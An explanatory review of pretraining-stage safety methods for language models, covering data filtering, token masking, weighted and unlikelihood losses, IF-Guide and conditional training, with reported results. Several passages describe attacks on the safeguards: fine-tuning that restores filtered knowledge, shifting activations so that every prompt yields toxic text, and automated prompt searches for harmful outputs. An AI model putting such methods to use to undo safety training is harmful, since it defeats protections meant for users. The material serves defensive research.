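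Open-book ability can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers only.

They also tried giving the models false beliefs instead of leaving them ignorant, by adding papers that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. This wasn't convincingly better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' exam scores. They speculate that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

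#### The Anthropic study

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a weaker effect in an Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed it, and pretrained models from scratch on the remaining text. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities.

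That percentage seems to measure the drop in accuracy above chance. An unofficial summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the accuracy as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If the test had four options per question, chance would be 25%, and accuracy above chance would have fallen from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the reported third. On this test, then, the filtered model kept most of the unfiltered model's harmful knowledge. The unfiltered model didn't know much to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how completely the same filter would work for a more capable one.

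#### Why knowledge and manners differ

The results on knowledge and on toxicity seem to conflict. To investigate, O'Brien and colleagues attacked several SafeLM models. The filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples of the unwanted behaviour could still elicit it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what the model has to learn. A model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from scattered hints in ordinary text, because neither requires precise knowledge. A laboratory technique consists of exact facts that appear in few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. No experiment has yet tested this hypothesis by varying the kind of target while keeping the filter, the model and the attacks the same. Still, it explains the existing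 results better than a general rule that filtering helps or harms.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Even when a filter targets knowledge, its designers have to decide what to do with a useful document that contains a few dangerous lines. A model can learn from such lines. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, but the model picked up some basic French from stray phrases that the pages quoted. Filtering out the French by removing whole documents would have meant deleting those English pages too.

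Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of closely related fields such as biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared two treatments of the medical tokens.

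Loss masking leaves the text intact, but the model does not train to predict the medical tokens. With $m^i_j = 0$ for a flagged token and 1 for any other, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} m^i_j \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i_j \mid x^{<i},\, x^i_{<j}\right).$$

The model still processes the flagged tokens as context for the other tokens, so it can learn something about them indirectly. Removal replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model is never shown the medical words but has to learn from sentences with missing words.

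In theory, loss masking would also solve the problem of the hostile thread. If a developer masked whole segments the scorer flagged, the model would read the abuse but train only on the acceptable replies to it. A perfectly fitted model would write the insult as rarely as one trained with control tokens, and would not need a good token in the prompt. Rathi and Radford did not test their method on toxicity.

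#### Labelling the tokens

Labelling single tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder for Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and picked out 600 features that respond to medical content. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded unusually strongly, then also marked neighbouring tokens with a weaker response. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" can then be labelled medical, even though "catheter" is the only obviously medical word in it.

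Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they ran it on a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce its labels. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages. A classifier trained only on labels for whole documents or sentences still learned to pick out individual tokens, and filtering with it was only slightly less effective.

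Errors in the final labels weakened filtering more. When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering clearly less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging more text, but the model then loses more of its other abilities and needs more training to recover them.

#### Effects at different scales

Rathi and Radford compared the filters by using each to delete between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then training models with 521 million parameters on the rest. Among models with the same level of medical knowledge, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better.

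Rathi and Radford then asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. To match a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about a thirtieth of that model's compute if documents had been filtered, and less than a seven-thousandth if tokens had been removed. The gaps were smaller for smaller models, so filtering became more effective with scale. That is encouraging, but even the largest model was small, and they warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

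Prediction loss may overstate how well a method works if the method acts directly on the loss, so the researchers also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on subjects less related to medicine. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer from a token-filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

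Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests are less favorable to document filtering than *Deep Ignorance* is. They measured how much medical text an attacker needs to restore a 1.8-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with an unlearning method that, like circuit breaking, disrupts the network's internal representation of the subject after pretraining.

| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it |
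|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

The figures are multiples of the amount needed for unlearning. Document filtering was only slightly more durable than unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found more than a tenfold advantage. The studies differ in model size, breadth of subject and how they measure recovery, so it's hard to say which result would hold elsewhere. Larger models also needed less of this text relative to their pretraining compute, although this decline was steeper for unlearning than for filtering.

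#### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer usually wants a model to decline questions about a forbidden subject instead of answering them with nonsense. The toxicity results suggest that declining should be harder for a model that has never encountered the subject. Rathi and Radford checked this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then testing them on new examples of both.

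The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many of the new health questions as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst, because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

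Rathi and Radford think that the model learns to refuse text made of tokens it has not trained on, which is easy to recognize if the filter has removed a subject thoroughly. Document filtering probably makes this harder, since medical terms survive in pages that are mainly about something else. If they are right, a filtered model should also have trouble telling forbidden subjects apart, and it did. It was almost as good as the unfiltered model at separating medical from other text, but worse at separating neurology from infectious diseases. A developer who wants to allow questions about one and refuse the other could not rely on this method.

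Toxic text is harder to distinguish because most insults use words that also appear in harmless sentences. A model has to recognise abuse from how people use the words, not from unfamiliar vocabulary. Rathi and Radford still suspect that their results extend to filtering for character traits and for stories about misaligned AI, but they present no experiment on this, and their own explanation gives some reason to doubt it.

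### What developers disclose

Developers of large models commonly filter pretraining data for safety, but outsiders can learn little about how well this works. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how they had removed it, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result. The Anthropic study is more informative, but it describes an experiment rather than the data used to train a released product.

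Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing reports from 2024 and 2025. Newer reports don't necessarily make the effect of filtering easier to judge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens that the company calls diverse, curated and high-quality. After safety training with reinforcement learning, the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but these figures don't show how much the selection of pretraining data contributed. Measuring that contribution would require training a second model in the same way on unfiltered text, which is expensive at this size.

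## Weighted losses and penalties

A filter gives each piece of text a weight of one or zero in the loss. Developers can also use weights in between, so that bad text counts for less, or negative weights, so that training makes bad text less likely. Korbak and colleagues tested three losses of this kind. All three leave the corpus unchanged, and the finished model needs no control token in its prompt.

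### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is maximum likelihood training in which each segment counts in proportion to the exponential of its reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \exp\left(R(x^i)/\beta\right) \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i \mid x^{<i}\right)$$

A smaller value of the setting $\beta$ makes the reward matter more. Since the rewards used in 2023 never exceed zero, a flawless segment has a weight of 1 and any other segment has a weight between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the ordinary gradient, the direction in which it moves the network's parameters, by this weight. It therefore still makes every segment more likely, even the worst, but has a weaker effect on segments with lower rewards.

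The ideal solution follows from the same calculation as for maximum likelihood. If segment $s$ follows a certain context $n_s$ times, it contributes $n_s \exp(R(s)/\beta) \log \pi(s)$ to the total, and the best probability is proportional to the factor in front of the logarithm. With $p(s)$ for the segment's frequency in the corpus and $Z$ for the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, this gives

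$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(s)\, \exp\left(R(s)/\beta\right).$$

This is Korbak's solution for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the corpus in place of the pretrained model.

Suppose the scorer gives every toxic segment of the invented corpus a reward of −0.9 and every other segment a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, toxic segments have a weight of $e^{-0.9} \approx 0.407$, and the probability of the insult becomes

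$$\frac{0.018 \times 0.407 + 0.002}{0.05 \times 0.407 + 0.95} \approx 0.96\%.$$

That is about half the original 2%, whereas conditioning on the good token gave 0.21%. Other values of $\beta$ give the following results.

| $\beta$ | Weight of a toxic segment | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.914 | 1.85% |
| 1 | 0.407 | 0.96% |
| 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.21% |

Korbak and colleagues used $\beta = 1$ for toxicity. A toxicity probability cannot exceed 1, so every sentence had a weight of at least $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Even a perfectly fitted model would have kept more than a third of its most toxic output, while control tokens reduced average toxicity more than tenfold.

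The personal-data and code experiments both used $\beta = 10$, which makes the weights almost equal and RWR nearly equivalent to maximum likelihood training. In the personal-data experiment, a 50-character segment with one detected item has a reward of −0.02 and keeps a weight of $e^{-0.002}$, or about 0.998. In the code experiment, a 40-character line with one style violation keeps a weight of 0.9975.

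This arithmetic, which Korbak and colleagues do not give, suggests why RWR barely improved the misalignment score. It doesn't explain why the models also lost ability, since nearly equal weights should produce a nearly ordinary model. The drop in ability was much larger for toxicity than for personal data, and batch size is one possible cause. For toxicity, RWR and the closely related advantage-weighted regression used 1,024 sequences per update, compared with 64 for every other method. Because the number of training tokens was fixed, these models received a sixteenth as many updates. But the team had picked the batch sizes that gave the best training loss, so it is doubtful that smaller batches would have solved the problem.

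In theory, $\beta = 0.1$ looks like a better choice for toxicity. It gives obviously toxic segments almost no weight, while a sentence with a toxicity probability of 0.005 keeps 95% of its weight. Korbak and colleagues chose their settings by comparing trained models, so either they did not try this value or real networks behaved worse with it than the ideal solution does.

### Advantage-weighted regression

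RWR gives a low weight to everything in a hostile thread, including replies that are mild by the standards of that thread. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) first subtracts the reward that the model expected. The difference is called the advantage:

$$A(x^i_j) = R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)$$

Here $V_\theta$ is an estimate, made at each token, of the reward that the whole segment will get. It comes from a value head, an extra linear layer that turns the network's last internal representation into a single number. The value head and the language model share all the other layers and train together to maximise

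$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \exp\left(A(x^i_j)/\beta\right) \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j}\right) - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \left[V_\theta(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\right]^2.$$

The first sum trains the language model, the second trains the value head to predict rewards, and $\alpha$ divides the emphasis between them.

If the model predicts a reward of −0.6 in a hostile thread, a mild reply with a reward of −0.1 has an advantage of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, its weight is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. An insult with a reward of −0.9 has a weight of 0.74. Under RWR, the two weights are 0.90 and 0.41. AWR gives both replies more weight than RWR does, but the mild reply has 2.2 times the weight of the insult under either method.

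In general, if the estimate depends only on the text before a token, subtracting it multiplies the weights of all possible continuations by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. AWR therefore has the same ideal solution as RWR. The subtraction changes how much training each context receives, which matters only because a real network lacks the capacity to fit every context perfectly.

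AWR also has one more setting to tune, and the best values differed widely between preferences. For personal data, Korbak and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, a hundredth of the value for RWR. A 50-character segment with one detected item then counts 82% as much as a clean one in the same context, so the penalty is still mild. For code, they set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which weighted predicting rewards 19 times as heavily as predicting text. AWR performed about as poorly as RWR.

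### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training treats good segments in the ordinary way and lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\, R(x^i) > t} \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i \mid x^{<i}\right) + \alpha \sum_{i:\, R(x^i) \le t}\; \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta\left(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j}\right)\right)$$

The second part is highest when the model gives each flagged token a probability of zero. The developer has to choose the threshold $t$ and the penalty strength $\alpha$.

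A network does not set probabilities directly. It gives each token $a$ a raw score $z_a$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with $\pi_a = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. Differentiating both parts of the loss shows how hard training pushes on the logit:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a} \log \pi_a = 1 - \pi_a, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}\, \alpha \log(1 - \pi_a) = -\alpha\, \pi_a$$

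In a good segment, the upward push on a token is strongest when the token has a low probability. The downward push in a bad segment is proportional to the token's current probability, so it weakens as the token becomes less likely. With $\alpha = 1$, the downward push is −0.5 for a token with a probability of 50% and −0.01 for one with a probability of 1%.

This can penalize ordinary words more than offensive ones. Suppose the scorer flags the sentence "You are an idiot and the bus is late." If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 1% and "the" a probability of 20%, the loss pushes "the" down twenty times as hard as "idiot". Segments the scorer doesn't flag push "the" back up, so the net effect depends on how much text it flags.

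The balance is easy to calculate for a single token. In a given context, let $G$ be the share of all continuations that are in good segments, $g$ the share that are in good segments and start with the token, and $b$ the share that are in flagged segments and start with the token. If every other flagged token is rare in that position, the best probability is

$$\pi^* = \frac{g}{G + \alpha b}.$$

The table compares $\alpha = 0$, which is equivalent to masking the flagged text, with $\alpha = 1$. The first two rows use the invented corpus and the hostile thread from earlier, assuming the insult is a single token. The other rows are for a harmless word that comes next 98% of the time in both good and flagged text.

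| Token | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, whole corpus | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Insult, hostile thread | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| Predictable word, 5% of text flagged | 98% | 93% |
| Predictable word, half of text flagged | 98% | 49% |

The penalty barely affects an insult that is already rare and moderately affects one that is likely. It does much more damage to the predictable word. If the scorer flagged half the corpus, a perfectly fitted model would get that word wrong half the time.

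In the toxicity experiment, Korbak and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and flagged every sentence with a toxicity probability above 0.00078. Their cutoff for control tokens was somewhat stricter, and only about 5% of sentences passed it, so the unlikelihood penalty probably also applied to a large part of the corpus. This would explain why the model became very bad at predicting the last word of a passage. However, it also became the hardest to provoke into toxic replies.

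For personal data, unlikelihood training achieved little, and the model was the easiest of all to attack. The gradient again suggests an explanation, though nobody has tested it. Any particular surname or email address is already improbable, so the penalty hardly affects it. Slightly discouraging each of thousands of names leaves the model about as likely as before to write some name. Insults come from a much smaller vocabulary and are easier to predict, so the penalty should affect them more.

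### Penalising the tokens behind toxic output

A loss that acts on whole segments discounts or punishes a dozen words because of one. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, instead pick out individual tokens, and they choose them by their estimated effect on the model. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a piece of training text counted slightly more. The score of a token $x_j$ is

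$$S_j = \left(g_{\text{tox}} - g_{\text{safe}}\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\left(x_j \mid x_{<j}\right).$$

The last factor is the change in parameters that would make this token more likely. The vector $g_{\text{tox}}$ is the average change that would make a set of toxic continuations more likely, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the same for harmless continuations. Subtracting $g_{\text{safe}}$ keeps common words such as "the" from scoring high. $H$, which describes the curvature of the loss, is too large to invert exactly, so the method approximates its inverse. A high score means that learning to predict the token also makes the model more toxic, whether or not the token itself is offensive.

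Deleting the most influential documents, the obvious way to use such scores, worked badly. Removing up to 10% of the training examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them lowered it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting text. Coalson and colleagues therefore keep the documents and select tokens with scores in the top 1%, starting with the documents where such tokens are most concentrated. They add one neighbouring token on each side and stop when they have selected 2% of the corpus. They then train a new model to maximise

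$$\sum_{j \notin T} \log \pi_\theta\left(x_j \mid x_{<j}\right) - \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log \pi_\theta\left(x_j \mid x_{<j}\right),$$

where $T$ is the set of selected tokens. This penalty is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, and it behaves differently from unlikelihood when a token is rare.

| Treatment of a bad token | Push on its logit | At 50% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | $1 - \pi$ | +0.50 | +0.99 |
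| RWR, weight 0.407 | $0.407\,(1 - \pi)$ | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | $-\pi$ | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| IF-Guide, $\lambda = 1$ | $-(1 - \pi)$ | −0.50 | −0.99 |

The IF-Guide penalty gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, and the objective can grow without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. This makes the penalty effective but hard to control. With $\lambda$ above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

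#### Results and side effects

Coalson and colleagues pretrained models of 160 million to about one billion parameters, each for four passes over one billion tokens of web text. They had each model generate 25 continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts and counted the prompts for which Detoxify rated at least one continuation as toxic. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on harmless text, so lower is better. It is not available for reward-augmented decoding, which uses a second model to steer word choice during generation.

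| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Filtering by word list | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Filtering with Detoxify | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 13.8% | n/a |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |
| IF-Guide with reward-augmented decoding | 2.0% | n/a |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than filtering or preference tuning, but it also raised perplexity considerably. The billion-parameter model predicted harmless text less well than an ordinary 410-million-parameter model, which had a perplexity of 20.8. The increase was only about 4% in the smallest model and 29% in one with the Llama 3.2 architecture. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increase to the small amount of training data and expect the method to scale well, but they could not test whether it does.

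An experiment with the 410-million-parameter model separates the effect of token selection from that of the penalty. When training only ignored the selected tokens ($\lambda = 0$), the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 57.5% to 26%, compared with 33.4% after filtering with Detoxify. Adding the penalty lowered the share to about 9%. Precise targeting therefore accounts for most of the improvement in percentage points, with almost no increase in perplexity. However, the result is sensitive to how many neighbouring tokens are included. The share was 43% with none and 45% with two on each side instead of one.

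Detoxify was also used to select the toxic examples that define $g_{\text{tox}}$, so it isn't a neutral measure of the method's success. A different classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotypes, still showed an advantage for the method on Pythia-1B, but a smaller one. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 56% to 23%, compared with 41% for both Detoxify filtering and preference tuning.

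Coalson and colleagues also examined the models layer by layer. In Pythia-1B, the ordinary model and the preference-tuned one both began to favour toxic words around the tenth layer, and tuning weakened this only in the last three layers. The IF-Guide model never favoured them, and they take this to mean that it avoids toxic concepts entirely. But when they shifted its final activations in one direction, every prompt produced a toxic continuation. The model had apparently learned to suppress toxicity, and someone with access to its weights could reverse that.

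#### Computing cost

Scoring one billion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. Faster arithmetic and a 160-million-parameter scoring model reduce this to 7.5 hours. For larger models, the tokens selected with the small model worked about as well as those selected with the larger models themselves.

At the faster rate, scoring 20 trillion tokens would take 150,000 processor-hours, which is feasible for a large laboratory. But nobody knows whether such a small model could choose tokens for a model a thousand times its size. Coalson and colleagues say the method is not yet practical at commercial scale.

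IF-Guide's loss can also be applied to models that have already been pretrained. Training them with it for up to 800 million more tokens reduced toxicity by a similar factor and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%. These models included Pythia-2.8B, which was too large for the researchers to pretrain. For IF-Guide at least, applying the loss after pretraining reduced the models' abilities much less than applying it from the start.

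### Judging the model's own text

These losses only use text already in the corpus, however finely a developer sets the weights. Reinforcement learning also scores text the model writes. Korbak and colleagues tried it for fine-tuning their small models but left it out of the study because it performed worse than supervised methods.

Three years later, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, brought it into pretraining at Meta. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, requires a strong model that has already been through post-training. At each step it does the following:

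1. Take a passage from the corpus and split off its next 128 tokens.
2. Collect candidates for these 128 tokens: the original text, a rewrite by the strong model, and up to 16 attempts by the model in training.
3. Have the strong model judge the candidates for quality, combined with safety or factual accuracy where that is the aim.
4. Train the model to prefer the best candidate to the worst.

The last step usually uses direct preference optimisation. If $c$ is the passage so far, $y^+$ the best candidate and $y^-$ the worst, the loss to minimise is

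$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid c)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. The loss raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse, and the push fades once the model clearly prefers the better one.

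The original text and the rewrite matter most at the start, when the model's own attempts are poor. As the model improves, the judge picks its attempts more often. Only the continuation changes, so an unsafe passage stays as context and the model is regularly trained to continue hostile text politely.

#### Gains

In the main experiments, Tan and colleagues continued training an existing model with 1.4 billion parameters for 2,000 steps. The table compares the model trained for each aim with one given ordinary continued pretraining on the same corpus. Higher numbers are better in every row.

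| Aim and measure | Starting model | Ordinary training | Self-Improving Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: average of five tests | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |
| Factual accuracy: average of five tests | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Quality: share of comparisons won against the starting model | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |

Training the model for either safety or factuality did not improve the other, so the reward has to include every property the developer wants.

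GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the attempts for quality and factual accuracy during training and also graded the finished models, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. Scores on tests without a judge improved too, but by less. The model trained for quality rose from 47.6% to 50.8% on a set of standard multiple-choice benchmarks. The safety result is more independent because a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama model judged the attempts during training. The safety gains were largest on text like the training data and much smaller on a set of directly unsafe requests, where the score rose only from 39.5 to 49.0.

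Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch for 21,000 steps, with a single attempt per passage and a simpler loss that trains only on the winning candidate. Safety rose from 85.2 with ordinary pretraining to 97.5. Training on the rewrites without a judge reached 96.7, so the judge contributed little to safety. It improved quality more. On ordinary passages, the model trained with the judge won 32.4% of comparisons against the finished 1.4-billion-parameter model, while the one trained on rewrites alone won 1.6%.

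Safety scores need careful interpretation here because nonsense counts as safe. In one test, a model trained on its own attempts without a judge collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols, but its safety score was 99.5, the highest in the study.

#### Costs

The best results needed 16 attempts per passage, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining. At their settings of 256 passages per step and 2,000 steps, training covers 512,000 passages, or about 66 million tokens of continuation. The model has to write 16 times as many tokens, about one billion. A large model compares every pair of attempts, which takes 120 judgements per passage, or 61 million in all, almost one for every token that ordinary training would have used directly.

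Comparing all the attempts with a single reference text would need far fewer judgements, but it gave worse results. Using a smaller judge is a better way to reduce computation, although with eight attempts per passage, the model trained with the fine-tuned Llama judge won 72.1% of quality comparisons, against 84.3% with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Tan and colleagues defend the extra computation by arguing that developers may run out of new text before they run out of computing power.

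They did not compare their method with control tokens, but they suggest training a model for both safe and unsafe output, with a control token to switch between the two. A model that always steers toward safe text cannot write convincing dialogue for a film's villain, so they think this may be better than removing the ability to produce unsafe text.

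## The direct comparison of five objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared control tokens, filtering, unlikelihood training, RWR and AWR in a single experiment, which they presented at a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference in 2023. The claim that control tokens work best comes from this experiment.

### The models and the measures

For each of three preferences (no offensive language, no personal data, tidy Python code), they pretrained one model with each objective and another with standard maximum likelihood training. Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the most efficient amount for a model of this size according to the scaling laws of the time. The training text was 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, for the first two preferences and 1.5 million Python files from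 GitHub for the third.

To measure unwanted text, the researchers calculated each model's misalignment score from 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens. The models generated these samples without a prompt, except for the model trained with control tokens, which was prompted with the good token.

As a proxy for general ability, they measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They collected $N = 4{,}096$ texts $x_i$ written by GPT-3, each up to 64 tokens long, and estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence as

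$$D \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{\pi_\theta(x_i)}.$$

The result is low if the small model gives GPT-3's text a high probability. For code, the researchers used Codex, a 12-billion-parameter programming model, instead of GPT-3.

They then looked at the trade-off between the two measures. An objective is on the Pareto frontier if no other objective beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other.

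### Results

The table covers both measures, together with further tests of ability and an automated attack.

| Objective | Unwanted text | Ability | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Least for toxicity and personal data, second on code | Close to standard training on text, weaker on code | Much safer than standard training for toxicity and personal data |
| Filtering | Least on code, second for the other two | Furthest from GPT-3 for personal data and code | Among the safest overall |
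| Unlikelihood | Much less for toxicity, slightly less for the other two | Poor for toxicity and code, normal for personal data | Safest for toxicity, least safe for personal data |
| RWR | Slightly less than standard training | Clearly reduced, most of all for toxicity | Somewhat safer than standard training |
| AWR | Slightly less than standard training | Clearly reduced, most of all for toxicity | Somewhat safer than standard training |

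Conditional training was the only objective on the best trade-off curve for all three preferences. For toxicity, it had both the lowest misalignment score of the five objectives and the smallest distance from GPT-3. Its misalignment score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for standard training. If each of the 4,096 samples scored either 0 or 1, those averages would correspond to four or five toxic samples for conditional training and 58 for standard training. The reduction was similarly large in the worst cases, measured by the highest score expected among 25 samples.

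For personal data and code, conditional training was on the trade-off curve but was not the best objective on both measures. Korbak and colleagues call it strictly optimal on code in one caption. That cannot be right, because they also report that filtering had a lower misalignment score on code.

Filtering did better than its reputation suggests, with the lowest or second-lowest misalignment for every preference. Like conditional training, it was still improving when training ended. But for two of the three preferences, it moved the models further from GPT-3 than any other objective did.

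#### Attacks

To attack the models, Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, to search for prompts that would bring out bad text. In each round, they gave it four example prompts from a pool, and it generated 20 new ones. The model under attack generated 512 replies to each new prompt, and the prompt's score $u$ was the average badness of those replies. They chose examples for the next round with probability proportional to $\exp(u/\beta)$. For toxicity, $\beta$ was 0.1, so a prompt that scored 0.5 was about 150 times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 0. Each search ran for ten rounds, and they repeated it ten times for each model.

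On toxicity and personal data, the average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower for conditional training than for standard training. But none of the objectives made a model safe. Scores for all of them were still rising in the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker would have done better.

With unlikelihood training, the most effective prompt against the toxicity model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.008, compared with 0.16 for conditional training. A fixed set of difficult prompts was just as ineffective, so the low score was not due to a failed search for prompts. Part of this robustness may come from damage to the model, since nonsense also counts as non-toxic. But the model's samples repeated words only slightly more than usual, which suggests that it had not broken down completely.

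On code, the most effective prompt scored 0.71 against conditional training and 0.41 against standard training. The result for conditional training is less bad than it looks, because the code scores covered the prompt as well as the reply. The prompt put ten assignments on one line, separated by semicolons, so it broke the style guide many times before the model had written anything.

#### Further tests of ability

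Distance from GPT-3 measures capability only indirectly, so Korbak and colleagues added three direct tests. One of them, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard training in both the toxicity and personal-data experiments. The other objectives mostly lowered accuracy, especially in the toxicity experiment, but unlikelihood training matched standard training in the personal-data experiment.

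GLUE is a collection of text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Each model received further training on each task, so the scores measure how useful its pretraining was for learning these tasks and don't depend on the text it would generate. The table gives averages over eight tasks.

| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
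|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model of the same size without pretraining scored 53.4, so in the toxicity experiment RWR lost most of the benefit of pretraining. For personal data, unlikelihood and AWR both scored above conditional training, but by less than the variation between repeated runs. Conditional training is the best of the five for toxicity and one of several good choices for personal data.

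Conditional training lost more clearly on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests that check whether the code works. Filtering, RWR and AWR all matched or beat it. Only filtering matched standard training, and only on the more lenient measure, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts passes.

This test may have put conditional training at a disadvantage. Unlike the test of coding style, it blocked both control tokens after the first one, so the model had to write whole functions in a format that was rare in its training data. Nobody has checked how much this mattered. It is also possible that training a model to favour tidy lines does little to make its programs work.

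Conditional training also made the samples slightly less varied, and filtering had the same effect to a lesser degree. The measure of variety was the entropy of the words over 2,048 samples, which is higher when a model uses a wider range of words more evenly. Unlikelihood, RWR and AWR kept about the same variety as standard training but repeated words within a sample slightly more.

### Pretraining against fine-tuning

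Korbak and colleagues also tested whether developers could get the same results by adding feedback later. They took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and fine-tuned them on the remaining tokens with each of the five objectives. These fine-tuning runs were long by normal standards, since earlier work cited in the paper used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget for fine-tuning.

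Conditional training from the start gave lower misalignment scores than either kind of fine-tuning for all three preferences. The gap was significant for toxicity and personal data. The paper gives exact scores for personal data.

| When feedback began | Tokens trained with feedback | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| After half of training | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
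| After 90% of training | About 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

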